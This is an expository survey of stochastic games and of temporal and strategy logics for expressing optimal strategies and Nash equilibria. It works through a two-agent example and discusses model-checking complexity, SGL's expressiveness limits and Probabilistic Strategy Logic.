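# Optimal strategies and Nash equilibria as logical formulas over stochastic games

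## Stochastic games, strategies and the claims to be checked

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a system in which several agents choose actions and chance partly determines what follows. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 for two players with opposed interests. Computer scientists now use it to describe robots that cross the same floor, devices that share a radio channel, or the parties to a security protocol. People who build such a model usually have a question about strategies, such as whether a controller follows an optimal strategy, meaning that no other controller could do better, or whether a protocol is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by departing from it alone.

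Several logics can express the claims that a strategy is optimal or that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. For some kinds of strategy, an algorithm can decide whether such a formula is true of a given game. Much depends on details that informal discussions of games often omit, such as how much an agent may remember and whether it may toss coins. "Optimal" also has several meanings, and in the same game a strategy can be optimal in one sense but not in another.

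### Games

In a turn-based stochastic game, one agent chooses an action at each state, and the next state is then drawn at random from a probability distribution. Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, define such a game by a finite set of agents, a set S of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function P. Each state belongs to exactly one agent. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A labelling assigns states atomic propositions, simple facts such as "goal" or "crash" that formulas can mention. Every state offers at least one action, so play goes on forever. A game that would normally end instead enters a state whose only action leads back to itself.

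In a concurrent stochastic game, all agents choose actions at the same time in every state, and the distribution over next states depends on all their actions together. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, treat the turn-based game as the special case in which exactly one agent has a real choice in each state. The game is a Markov decision process if the same agent has the choice in every state, and a Markov chain if no agent ever has a choice.

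When k agents act concurrently and each has two actions, there are 2^k combinations of actions, so a table of transition probabilities for every combination grows exponentially with the number of agents. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, point out that this distorts statements about computational complexity, because an algorithm that takes exponential time in the size of such a table takes doubly exponential time in the number of agents. They avoid the problem by letting only a fixed number of agents act in any one state.

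The running example is a turn-based game with two agents and two states in which anyone has a choice.

- At s0, agent 1 plays *risk* or *pass*. Risk leads with probability 0.5 to a state that satisfies only t1, the goal of agent 1, and otherwise to a dead end. Pass leads to s1 for certain.
- At s1, agent 2 plays *help* or *grab*. Help leads with probability 0.8 to a state that satisfies both t1 and t2, the goal of agent 2, and otherwise to a dead end. Grab leads with probability 0.9 to a state that satisfies only t2, and otherwise to a dead end.

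Agent 1 is like an inventor who can either gamble on a product alone or hand the design to a partner. The partner can then share the proceeds or keep them, and keeping them gives the partner slightly better odds.

### Goals and payoffs

A play is an infinite sequence of states, and an agent's goal is the set of plays that count as a success for that agent. The simplest goal is reachability, which requires the play to visit a target state at least once. Both goals in the running example are reachability goals. The goal of reaching t1 is usually written ◇t1, read "eventually t1".

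Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes richer goals. It extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators about the order of events along a play. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds until then. The operators ◇ ("eventually") and □ ("always") can be defined using U. For example, □¬crash is the goal of never crashing, and □(request → ◇grant) is the goal that a grant follows every request. Some papers use ω-regular goals, which are those that finite automata reading infinite sequences can recognise. These include every LTL goal.

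A single play either meets an agent's goal or does not. Because the outcome depends partly on chance, an agent's payoff here is the probability that its goal is met. In *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* (2019), an agent may instead have several LTL goals, each with a numerical reward, and its payoff is the expected total reward.

### Strategies

An agent's strategy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every history of play, where a history is the finite sequence of states so far. This definition doesn't limit the agent's memory, so a strategy could assign a different choice to each of infinitely many histories, and no finite machine could then carry it out.

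Gerlach and colleagues describe a strategy as an automaton with a set Q of modes. The automaton starts in some mode, moves to a new mode as it observes each state, and picks its action based on the current mode and state. The size of Q measures the strategy's memory. A strategy with one mode is memoryless, so its choice depends only on the current state. A strategy with at most k modes, for a k fixed in advance, is a k-memory or bounded-memory strategy. A finite-memory strategy has a finite Q, with no limit on its size fixed in advance. For example, a robot that must alternate between two rooms, and decides in the corridor between them which to enter, needs two modes because the corridor looks the same on each visit. Whether some questions have an algorithm depends on whether memory is bounded or only finite.

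Whether or not it uses memory, a strategy is deterministic if it always picks one action and randomised if it may pick by chance. A finite game has finitely many memoryless deterministic strategies, which a program could list, but it has a continuum of memoryless randomised strategies if the agent has at least two actions in some state.

How much randomisation helps depends on the game. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use repeated rock-paper-scissors, a concurrent game, with the objective of winning a round before the opponent does. An agent that plays each move with probability 1/3 wins first with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. A deterministic strategy guarantees only probability 0, since some opponent strategy beats its first move. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, collect the known results for turn-based games between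 two agents with exactly opposed goals. If the goals are ω-regular and the game is finite, both agents have deterministic finite-memory strategies that guarantee as much as any strategy can. They warn that this does not carry over to equilibria among agents whose goals are not opposed, where each class of strategies gives a different problem.

### The Markov chain a profile induces

A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent. Once it is in place nobody has a choice left, and the game becomes a Markov chain. The states of this chain are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the game and q records the current mode of every agent's automaton. The chain moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability

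Σ_a act(q, s, a) · P(s, a, s′)

if q′ is the combination of modes that follows q on observing s, and with probability 0 otherwise. Here act(q, s, a) is the probability that the agent who owns s picks action a. For memoryless profiles the modes drop out, and the chain has the same states as the game. For strategies with unlimited memory the chain needs a state for every history, so it is generally infinite.

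The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities along it, and a standard construction extends these path probabilities to the probability of any LTL goal. If the profile leaves out one agent's strategy, the game becomes a Markov decision process for that agent, in which the transition probabilities account for the other agents' strategies.

In the running example, each agent makes at most one choice in a play from s0, so memory is useless and there are four deterministic profiles to consider.

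| Agent 1 at s0 | Agent 2 at s1 | Payoff of agent 1 | Payoff of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk | help | 0.5 | 0 |
| risk | grab | 0.5 | 0 |
| pass | help | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| pass | grab | 0 | 0.9 |

The top two rows agree because play never reaches s1 after risk. Two numbers describe any randomised profile: the probability p that agent 1 plays risk, and the probability q that agent 2 would play help. The payoffs are then

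u1(p, q) = 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p)q

u2(p, q) = (1 − p)(0.9 − 0.1q).

### What "optimal" can mean

The claim that agent 1 has an optimal strategy can be read in at least three ways. Below, σ and σ′ are strategies of agent 1, τ is a strategy of agent 2, and u1(σ, τ) is agent 1's payoff.

A strategy σ is a *best response* to a fixed opponent strategy τ if u1(σ, τ) ≥ u1(σ′, τ) for every σ′. In the running example, pass is the best response to help, since 0.8 exceeds 0.5, and risk is the best response to grab, since 0.5 exceeds 0.

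A strategy is *dominant* if it is a best response to everything the other agents might do. For agent 1, this means u1(σ, τ) ≥ u1(σ′, τ) for every σ′ and every τ. Agent 1 has no such strategy, even if it randomises. Its payoff is 0.8 − 0.3p against help, which is highest only at p = 0, and 0.5p against grab, which is highest only at p = 1, so no single p is best against both. Agent 2's dominant strategy is grab, which earns it more than help if agent 1 passes. If agent 1 takes the risk, both earn agent 2 nothing.

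A strategy σ for agent 1 is *maximin-optimal* if no other strategy guarantees a higher payoff in the worst case over opponents. In symbols, the infimum of u1(σ, τ) over all τ equals the supremum over σ′ of the infimum of u1(σ′, τ) over all τ. That supremum is the value of the game for agent 1. In the running example, the worst case for agent 1 is always grab, which leaves it with 0.5p. This is largest at p = 1, so risk is maximin-optimal and the value is 0.5. In some games no strategy attains the supremum, but for every ε > 0 there is an ε-optimal strategy, which guarantees a payoff within ε of the value.

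A dominant strategy is always maximin-optimal, because a strategy that does at least as well against each opponent does at least as well against the worst one. The converse fails, as risk shows. It also fails for agent 2. Agent 1 can hold agent 2 to 0 by playing risk, so the value for agent 2 is 0, and every strategy guarantees that much. Help is therefore maximin-optimal for agent 2, even though grab never earns less than help and sometimes earns more.

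The literature uses "optimal" in more than one sense. Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, uses it in the maximin sense, as do Ummels and Wojtczak. In their opening example, Gerlach and colleagues give a formula for an "optimal" strategy that has to do best against each fixed behaviour of agent 2, which is dominance. In the running example, agent 1 has an optimal strategy under maximin but not under dominance. Readers therefore have to check the order of the quantifiers to know what "optimal" means in a specification.

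### Equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every agent plays a best response to the others. In the running example, four comparisons are enough to determine which deterministic profiles are equilibria.

- (risk, help) fails, because agent 1 would rather pass and get 0.8.
- (pass, help) fails, because agent 2 would rather grab and get 0.9.
- (pass, grab) fails, because agent 1 would rather take the risk and get 0.5.
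- (risk, grab) holds. Agent 1 would get 0 by passing, and agent 2 gets 0 whatever it plans.

So (risk, grab) is the only deterministic equilibrium, though there are others with randomisation, which a later section works out. Both agents would be better off under (pass, help), where each succeeds with probability 0.8, but once agent 1 has passed, agent 2 can do better by not helping. A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no agent can gain by deviating alone, not that the agents do well.

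In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. Under (pass, help), agent 1 loses by switching and agent 2 gains 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 by switching to grab, so the profile is a 0.1-equilibrium but not an ε-equilibrium for any smaller ε. Whether a gain of 0.1 is small enough to ignore depends on the application. Switching to grab might take effort that the model leaves out, in which case the profile could be stable in practice.

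Approximate equilibria also have a mathematical justification, because nobody knows whether concurrent games with no time limit always have an exact equilibrium, even for reachability goals. According to Rajasekaran and Vardi, an earlier paper claimed a two-agent counterexample, but later work found a flaw in the claim. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore use ε-equilibria, which exist for every ε > 0 for the objectives they study. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that the turn-based games they study always have a Nash equilibrium.

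Nash equilibrium has a familiar weakness in games that unfold over time: it can rely on non-credible threats. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of two players who can sign a document one after the other, and who both earn money only if both sign. The profile in which neither ever signs is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can earn anything by changing strategy alone. Yet it relies on the second player refusing to sign after the first has signed, even though signing would then pay.

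A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It is a profile that is an equilibrium from every state, including those that play does not reach. For strategies with memory, the usual definition requires an equilibrium after every history, since the agents can be in different modes at the same state. For memoryless strategies and reachability goals, the two versions coincide. In the signing game, only the profile in which both agents sign is subgame-perfect. In the running example, (risk, grab) is also subgame-perfect. Play never reaches s1, but if it did, grab would be the better choice for agent 2.

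### Model checking and what it costs

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide, yes or no, whether a given game satisfies a given formula from a given starting state. Kwiatkowska's example of a property to check in probabilistic model checking is that the maximum probability of an airbag failing to deploy within 0.02 seconds is at most 10⁻¹⁰. Simulation could only estimate this probability from a sample of runs. A model checker analyses the whole model, so if the formula is about all strategies, the result covers all of them.

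Whether model checking is feasible depends on the logic and the class of strategies. Complexity theory sorts decision problems by the resources an algorithm needs as the input grows.

- P: a deterministic algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: polynomial time suffices for an algorithm that may guess, so every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check.
- The polynomial hierarchy: NP and its extensions to a fixed number of alternating guesses, of the form "there is an x such that for every y ...".
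- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory suffices, with no limit on time.
- EXPTIME: exponential time suffices.
- EXPSPACE: an exponential amount of memory suffices.
- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs.

Each class from P to EXPSPACE contains those above it in the list. EXPTIME is known to be strictly larger than P, and EXPSPACE strictly larger than PSPACE. Other separations are still conjectures, including P ≠ NP, although Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports proofs of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class, so PSPACE-completeness gives both a lower and an upper bound on a problem's difficulty.

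These labels describe the worst case, and Brice cautions that they give only a partial view of practical difficulty. People routinely run exponential-time algorithms on small or well-structured inputs, sometimes choosing them over a polynomial-time method that is slow on small cases. Undecidability is different, since a faster computer does not help with it.

### Checking a profile and finding one

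Checking an equilibrium can mean either of two tasks, which Rajasekaran and Vardi call verification and realizability. Verification is deciding whether a given profile is an equilibrium. Realizability is deciding, given only a game, whether it has an equilibrium of a suitable kind. The formula for realizability puts the quantifier "there is a profile such that" in front of the condition that verification applies to one particular profile.

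To check whether a finite-memory profile is a Nash equilibrium, one first computes each agent's payoff in the Markov chain that the profile induces. Then, for each agent, one fixes the other agents' strategies and computes the best payoff the agent could obtain in the resulting Markov decision process. The profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent's best payoff exceeds its payoff under the profile. For (risk, grab), agent 1 can choose between payoffs of 0.5 and 0, and agent 2 gets 0 either way.

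Checking whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium is routine for small games, but it can take a lot of computation when the input is compact. Rajasekaran and Vardi study games that stop after a number of steps written in binary, so a few digits can describe a very long game. The agents have reachability goals, and their strategies are given as automata. Verifying a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, while verifying a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, even though subgame perfection is the stronger condition. If a profile is not subgame-perfect, then after some history an agent can profit at once from a small change to its strategy, and an algorithm with little memory can guess that history and compare the payoffs before and after the change. To violate the Nash condition, a deviation must be profitable from the start of the game, and it may need many changes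 that raise the agent's payoff only in combination.

Deciding whether the same games have any Nash equilibrium is trivial, because one always exists. Backward induction, which works from the last step to the first, produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is also a Nash equilibrium.

A designer usually wants to know more than whether an equilibrium exists. Ummels and Wojtczak observe that an earlier algorithm for finding an equilibrium may return one in which every agent loses with probability 1, even when the same game has another in which every agent wins with probability 1. It is more useful to ask whether there is an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given bounds, which Brice calls the constrained existence problem. In the running example, a deterministic profile of this kind exists if the bound requires only that agent 1 succeed with probability at least 0.5, but none exists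 if the bound requires agent 2 to succeed with positive probability.

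## Why comparing a probability with a fixed number is not enough

To check a property of optimal strategies or equilibria with a model checker, someone must first write it as a formula. The first logics for games with chance can only compare a payoff with a number that the designer supplies, as in "at least 0.5". This is enough to find out how much an agent can guarantee, but it is poorly suited to optimality and equilibrium, which compare two payoffs that may both be unknown to the designer in advance.

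### What a coalition can enforce

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for games without chance. Its main operator is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is any set of agents, called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the agents in A have strategies that make ψ hold from there, whatever the other agents do. In ATL, ψ contains one temporal operator at a time, while the larger logic ATL* allows any LTL goal. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) gives the example ⟨⟨α, β⟩⟩□¬fail, which means that two processes α and β can cooperate to keep a larger system from ever failing. Older logics without coalitions could only express whether all the processes together can prevent failure.

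We can try ATL on the running example by assuming for now that every gamble succeeds. Risk then always leads to t1, help leads to t1 and t2 together, and grab leads to t2 alone. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇t1 is true because agent 1 can take the risk. ⟨⟨2⟩⟩◇t2 is false because agent 1 might never pass. ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩◇(t1 ∧ t2) is true because agent 1 can pass and agent 2 can help.

PATL, which Chen and Lu proposed in 2007, adds a threshold. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩P≥c(ψ) means that the agents in A have strategies that make ψ hold with probability at least c, whatever strategies the other agents use. In the running example with its real probabilities, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥0.5(◇t1) is true, since risk succeeds half the time. The formula is false with a threshold of 0.51, because agent 1 can reach t1 with probability at most 0.5 if agent 2 would grab.

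*Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) also defines a dual operator, which expresses what a coalition cannot prevent. It gives the same answer from agent 2's side, namely that agent 2 can make agent 1 fail with probability at least 0.5, but not at least 0.51.

The largest threshold at which the formula is true is agent 1's maximin value. A model checker can therefore locate the value by trial, and if each query halves the remaining interval, ten queries pin it down to within a thousandth. But none of these queries expresses that a strategy is optimal. The nearest candidate is

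⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥0.5(◇t1) ∧ ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩P>0.5(◇t1),

which is true exactly when the value is 0.5. If the designer revises the model so that risk succeeds with probability 0.6, risk is still optimal, yet the formula becomes false. PATL also has no way to refer to one particular strategy, such as a controller that already exists.

### Strategies as variables

Strategy Logic has variables for strategies. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman proposed a first version in 2007 for turn-based games between two agents, and Mogavero and colleagues extended the idea to any number of agents, who may act at the same time. The quantifiers ∃x and ∀x range over strategies, and a binding (a, x) makes agent a follow strategy x. If the system has a third process γ, the cooperation property above becomes

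∃x ∃y ∀z (α, x)(β, y)(γ, z) □¬fail.

Writing (β, x) instead of (β, y) would make α and β share one strategy. An agent can also receive a new binding further inside the formula, while the other agents keep theirs. Rebinding is what makes the equilibrium formula possible. For agents 1 to n with LTL goals ψ1 to ψn, it is

∃x1 … ∃xn (1, x1) … (n, xn) ⋀ᵢ ( ∃y (i, y) ψi → ψi ).

The quantifiers and bindings at the front of the formula specify a strategy profile. The rest contains one implication for each agent i. The left side is true if agent i could reach its goal when it alone is rebound to some other strategy y. The right side is true if agent i reaches its goal under the original profile.

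This captures Nash equilibrium because the game involves no chance and, as Mogavero and colleagues point out, the strategies are deterministic. Each profile therefore produces a single play, on which each goal either holds or fails. An agent's payoff is 1 or 0, so the only gain is from 0 to 1, which the implication excludes. In the version of the running example where every gamble succeeds, three of the four deterministic profiles satisfy the test. The exception is (pass, grab), where agent 1 fails but could have succeeded by taking the risk. Even (pass, help) satisfies it, since agent 2 already succeeds and has no reason to grab.

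When the game includes chance, the same profile can lead to some plays where ψi holds and others where it fails, so ψi is no longer simply true or false of a profile. One fix is to choose a threshold ci for each agent and replace ψi with P≥ci(ψi). A deviation then violates the implication only if it raises the probability of ψi from below ci to at least ci.

In the running example, no choice of thresholds makes the formula reject both (risk, help) and (pass, grab), although neither is a Nash equilibrium. In (risk, help), agent 1 could deviate to raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and the formula rejects the profile only if c1 is greater than 0.5. In (pass, grab), agent 1 could raise its probability from 0 to 0.5, and the formula rejects the profile only if c1 is at most 0.5. Agent 2 cannot gain by deviating from either profile, so its threshold cannot make the formula reject them.

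Payoffs between 0 and 1 can also arise without chance, for example if a late success is worth less than an early one. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019) introduces SL[F] for such games. SL[F] is a version of Strategy Logic whose formulas have a satisfaction value between 0 and 1 instead of a truth value. The F stands for a set of functions that combine these values or reduce them, for example because of a delay. Since its formulas operate on the values, SL[F] can express ε-equilibria.

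*Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023), which presents a later logic of the same kind, gives an example in which Ann and Bob have to agree on one of three job candidates. Hiring the first is worth 0.5 to each of them, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 0.25 to Bob, and the third is worth 0.25 to Ann and 0.125 to Bob. In one equilibrium, Ann refuses only the first candidate and Bob accepts anyone, so they hire the second. Ann would get at most 0.5 by changing her strategy, and Bob would get at most 0.25 by changing his. But these logics assign a value to a single play, whereas a payoff in a stochastic game is a probability over all plays.

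### Stochastic Game Logic

In 2007, Baier, Brázdil and colleagues, in *Stochastic Game Logic*, combined probability thresholds with strategies that stay in force inside a formula. Baier and colleagues published a longer version under the same title in 2012. Their logic, SGL, is for turn-based stochastic games, and it has four kinds of formula:

- an atomic proposition p;
- a negation ¬Φ;
- a strategy quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Φ, for "the agents in A have strategies such that Φ";
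- a threshold formula P⋈λ(𝒜; Φ1, …, Φk), where ⋈ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥, λ is a rational number between 0 and 1, and 𝒜 is a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite automaton that accepts or rejects infinite sequences.

At each state along a play, the automaton reads which of the formulas Φ1 to Φk are true there. The threshold formula compares the probability that the automaton accepts the play with a fixed number. "And", "or" and the temporal operators need no separate grammar rules because small automata can express them. P≥0.5(◇t1), for example, is shorthand for a formula with such an automaton. The universal quantifier ‖A‖Φ, "for all strategies of the agents in A, Φ", abbreviates ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬Φ.

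A formula is true or false relative to a state s, the set A of agents whose strategies are already fixed, and those strategies α. At the outermost level, A is empty.

- ⟨⟨B⟩⟩Φ is true if the agents in B have strategies β such that Φ is true once β joins the record. Any agent in B that already had a strategy gives it up for the new one. Everybody else's strategy persists.
- P⋈λ(…) is true if the probability stands in the relation ⋈ to λ for every possible behaviour of the agents without a fixed strategy. SGL thus treats those agents as adversaries.

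ATL does not keep track of strategies already chosen. In ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□⟨⟨B⟩⟩◇p, the inner operator is evaluated in the full game again, so B must be able to reach p even against behaviour that A's chosen strategy rules out. In SGL, A's strategy remains fixed when the inner operators are evaluated. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩‖B‖⟨⟨C⟩⟩Φ therefore means that A has a strategy such that, whatever B chooses, C can respond to B's choice and make Φ true.

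Baier and colleagues use the example of a banker to show why an agent might also revise its own strategy. The banker wants a 90% chance of earning more than $100,000 within a year, and the ability, on any day, to have $120,000 available by the next day if everything goes wrong. An outer quantifier fixes the investment strategy, and an inner one replaces it with an emergency plan.

When SGL is used with a restricted class of strategies, the restriction applies only to the quantified agents. The adversaries may always use unlimited memory and randomisation. Baier and colleagues think of them as unpredictable intruders, while the cooperating agents should have strategies that are as simple as possible. According to the 2007 paper, randomisation gives the adversaries no advantage, since the threshold operator has the same meaning if they may only use deterministic strategies with memory. Restricting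 only the quantified agents can change the answer. Suppose that agent 1 wins if the robot that needs two modes to alternate between two rooms does not visit both rooms forever. Agent 1 always wins if ‖2‖ quantifies over memoryless deterministic strategies of the robot, but loses if the formula leaves the robot unquantified, because the robot may then alternate.

Persistence also has an odd side effect. Gerlach and colleagues give the example of a single agent that can stay in a state labelled p or move to one labelled q, and a formula that requires p at the next step and, from there, q at the step after. An agent with memory could produce this sequence by staying once and then moving. The formula is still false in SGL, because SGL evaluates the inner threshold formula with the agent's strategy restarted from the beginning, so the agent stays again. This matters only for strategies with memory,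 and only if one threshold formula is nested inside another at a later point of the play.

### An equilibrium with given payoffs

Persistence and revision together are enough to express an equilibrium whose payoffs are known. The following derivation uses only the semantics above. Let c1 and c2 be two rational numbers, and write P=c for the conjunction of P≤c and P≥c. Consider

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ ( P=c1(◇t1) ∧ P=c2(◇t2) ∧ ‖1‖P≤c1(◇t1) ∧ ‖2‖P≤c2(◇t2) ).

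The outer quantifier introduces a strategy profile, and the first two conditions fix its payoffs at c1 and c2. In the third condition, ‖1‖ ranges over all alternative strategies of agent 1 while agent 2's strategy stays fixed. The condition is true if none of them gives agent 1 more than c1, which makes agent 1's original strategy a best response. The fourth condition does the same for agent 2. The formula is therefore true exactly when the game has a Nash equilibrium with payoffs c1 and c2.

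With deterministic strategies, the formula is true in the running example for c1 = 0.5 and c2 = 0, with the profile (risk, grab). It is false for c1 = c2 = 0.8 because ‖2‖ includes grab, which would give agent 2 a payoff of 0.9.

One could remove the given numbers by writing one such formula for each possible pair of payoffs and joining them with "or". For memoryless deterministic strategies the list would be finite, but the designer would have to compute all the payoffs first and write a new formula whenever the model changed. With randomised strategies there can be infinitely many pairs. Dominance is even harder to express, because the payoff to beat depends on what the opponent does. For example, agent 2's dominant strategy, grab, earns 0.9(1 − p), which takes every value from 0 to 0.9 as agent 1 varies p.

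Thresholds can at least approximate an equilibrium with unknown payoffs, again by a derivation from the semantics. One payoff is at most another exactly when every number c that the first reaches, the second reaches too. A formula cannot run through every c, but it can run through the multiples of some ε = 1/m:

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ ⋀ᵢ ⋀_c ( ⟨⟨i⟩⟩P≥c(◇ti) → P≥c(◇ti) ), for i = 1, 2 and c = ε, 2ε, …, 1.

An exact equilibrium satisfies all the implications. If an agent could gain ε or more, some multiple of ε would lie above its old payoff and at most at its new one, and the implication for that multiple would fail. Every profile that satisfies all the implications is therefore an ε-equilibrium. In the running example with ε = 0.25, both (risk, grab) and (pass, help) pass, because agent 2's possible gain in (pass, help), from 0.8 to 0.9, crosses no multiple of 0.25. With ε = 0.1, only (risk, grab) passes.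 This approximation may be good enough for many applications, but it requires m implications per agent.

### Whether anyone has proved the limitation

*Probabilistic Strategy Logic* describes it as "widely believed" that earlier probabilistic logics without a dedicated equilibrium operator cannot express Nash equilibria. It argues more definitely that SGL cannot in general express an equilibrium, because SGL cannot compare the probabilities of two goals. The paper does not prove either claim.

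*Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) shows that, for games without chance, ATL* cannot express Strategy Logic's equilibrium formula. Two games are bisimilar if each can match the other step by step. ATL* formulas never distinguish bisimilar games, but the equilibrium formula sometimes does. This argument doesn't carry over to SGL, which can reproduce Strategy Logic's formula for games without chance by using thresholds of 1.

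*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) concerns Markov chains. Its logic, HyperPCTL*, can compare probabilities with each other and is strictly more expressive than PCTL*, which can only compare a probability with a fixed number. But Markov chains have no players making choices, so this result alone does not cover equilibria either.

Turn-based games always have a Nash equilibrium in unrestricted strategies, so any formula that is always true "expresses" that one exists. A proof that a logic cannot express equilibrium questions should therefore preferably use a constrained existence problem, such as whether there is an equilibrium in which agent 2 succeeds with positive probability.

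For memoryless deterministic strategies, a short derivation shows that no SGL formula expresses this in all games. It uses a version of the running example in which help succeeds with probability h ≥ 0.5 and grab succeeds with probability g. The only possible equilibrium in these strategies is (pass, help), which is an equilibrium exactly when h ≥ g.

Suppose that some SGL formula were true in exactly the games that have such an equilibrium. It contains finitely many constants, so there is a number t between 0.5 and 1 such that neither t nor 1 − t is among them. The formula is true when h = g = t. Each comparison in it is between a constant and one of the numbers 0, 1, 0.5, h, 1 − h, g and 1 − g, because each agent chooses at most once and an adversary does best or worst with one of its pure actions. A small enough increase in g moves none of these numbers past a constant, so the formula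 is still true. However, agent 2 now prefers to grab, so the equilibrium no longer exists.

This argument fails for randomised strategies, because a formula can use an agent's own randomisation to compare two probabilities. Suppose that labels in the running example show which action agent 2 picked at s1. An SGL formula can then state that agent 2 has a strategy that picks help with probability exactly 0.5 and under which, with probability at least 0.5, agent 2 either picks help and reaches t2 or picks grab and fails to reach it. That event has probability 0.5h + 0.5(1 − g), which is at least 0.5 exactly when h ≥ g. With the original numbers it is 0.45, so the formula is false, as it should be, because grab is better. The formula's only constant is 0.5, so the designer need not know h or g.

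This trick compares only two actions at a single state, so it is far from a general equilibrium formula. But a proof that SGL cannot express equilibria in randomised strategies would have to rule out every such trick, and the remark in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic* does not do that. For randomised strategies, it is therefore still only "widely believed" that SGL cannot express equilibria.

Research on computer security encountered the same problem and suggested a direct remedy. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) considers a program with two threads and a random scheduler. One thread counts a secret number down to zero and then sets a public variable to 2, while the other sets the variable to 1. If the secret is 0, the variable's final value is 1 with probability 1/4. For larger secrets that probability is smaller, so an observer who sees many runs can learn something about the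 secret. The program would be safe if the probability were the same for every secret, whatever that probability was, and comparing it with a fixed threshold cannot express this condition.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour therefore allow a formula to compare two probabilities, each for its own run of the system. In a game, each probability must also be tied to the agents' strategies. To test a best response, the strategies on the two sides of the comparison must differ only in one agent's strategy.

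## Best responses and equilibria in Probabilistic Strategy Logic

Benjamin Aminof, Marta Kwiatkowska, Bastien Maubert, Aniello Murano and Sasha Rubin introduced the logic PSL in *Probabilistic Strategy Logic*. Like Strategy Logic, PSL has strategy variables, but each probability in a PSL formula has its own binding of variables to agents. A formula can therefore compare an agent's payoffs under two strategy profiles that differ only in that agent's strategy, without the designer having to know either payoff.

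### Strategy variables and probability terms

PSL has three kinds of expression.

- History formulas φ are true or false after a finite history. They are atomic propositions p, negations ¬φ, disjunctions φ ∨ φ, quantified formulas ∃x φ, where x is a strategy variable, and inequalities τ ≤ τ.
- Arithmetic terms τ stand for numbers. They are rational constants, probabilities Pβ(ψ), and anything that addition, subtraction, multiplication and inversion (τ⁻¹) can make from these.
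- Path formulas ψ are true or false of an infinite play. They combine history formulas with ¬, ∨ and the temporal operators X and U, so every LTL goal is a path formula.

In the term Pβ(ψ), the binding β assigns a strategy variable to each agent. The term's value after a history h is the probability that ψ holds if, from h onwards, each agent follows the strategy that its variable stands for.

PSL's games are concurrent. In each state s every agent draws an action from the distribution that its strategy prescribes. If σ1 to σn are memoryless strategies, play moves from s to s′ with probability

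Σ_a σ1(s)(a1) × … × σn(s)(an) × P(s, a, s′),

where a = (a1, …, an) ranges over the combinations of actions. The product means that the agents randomise independently, even if β gives two of them the same variable. The running example fits this model if the transitions at s0 ignore agent 2's action and those at s1 ignore agent 1's.

In PSL, a strategy keeps its memory when one formula is nested inside another, whereas in SGL it restarts. PSL takes the preceding history into account when evaluating the inner formula, so an agent with memory can satisfy the earlier requirement to stay once in a state labelled p and then move to one labelled q.

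Inversion needs more care. The term P(◇(t1 ∧ t2)) × P(◇t2)⁻¹ is the probability that both agents succeed, given that agent 2 does. If agent 1 takes the risk, agent 2 never succeeds, so P(◇t2) is 0 and the term is undefined. By convention, any inequality containing an undefined term is false, so "at most 0.5" and "at least 0.5" are both false here. A designer who writes "more than 0.5" as "not at most 0.5" therefore gets a true formula even though the probability is undefined.

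### From payoffs to equilibria

Let ψ1 to ψk be goals, and let agent i receive the reward cij if the play satisfies ψj. Agent i's expected payoff under the binding β is the term

ui(β) = Σ_j cij × Pβ(ψj).

In the running example, each agent receives 1 only for achieving its own goal, so its payoff is the probability of achieving that goal. The weights also allow other payoffs. Suppose agent 2, the inventor's partner, holds shares in the inventor's business and also receives 0.25 whenever agent 1 succeeds. Agent 2 then earns 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1 under (pass, help), 0.9 under (pass, grab), and 0.125 if agent 1 takes the risk.

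Write β[i ↦ y] for the binding that gives agent i the variable y and otherwise agrees with β. The best-response formula is

BRi(β) = ∀y ( ui(β[i ↦ y]) ≤ ui(β) ).

Here y stands for any strategy to which agent i might switch. The equilibrium formula requires a best response from every agent:

NE(β) = BR1(β) ∧ … ∧ BRn(β).

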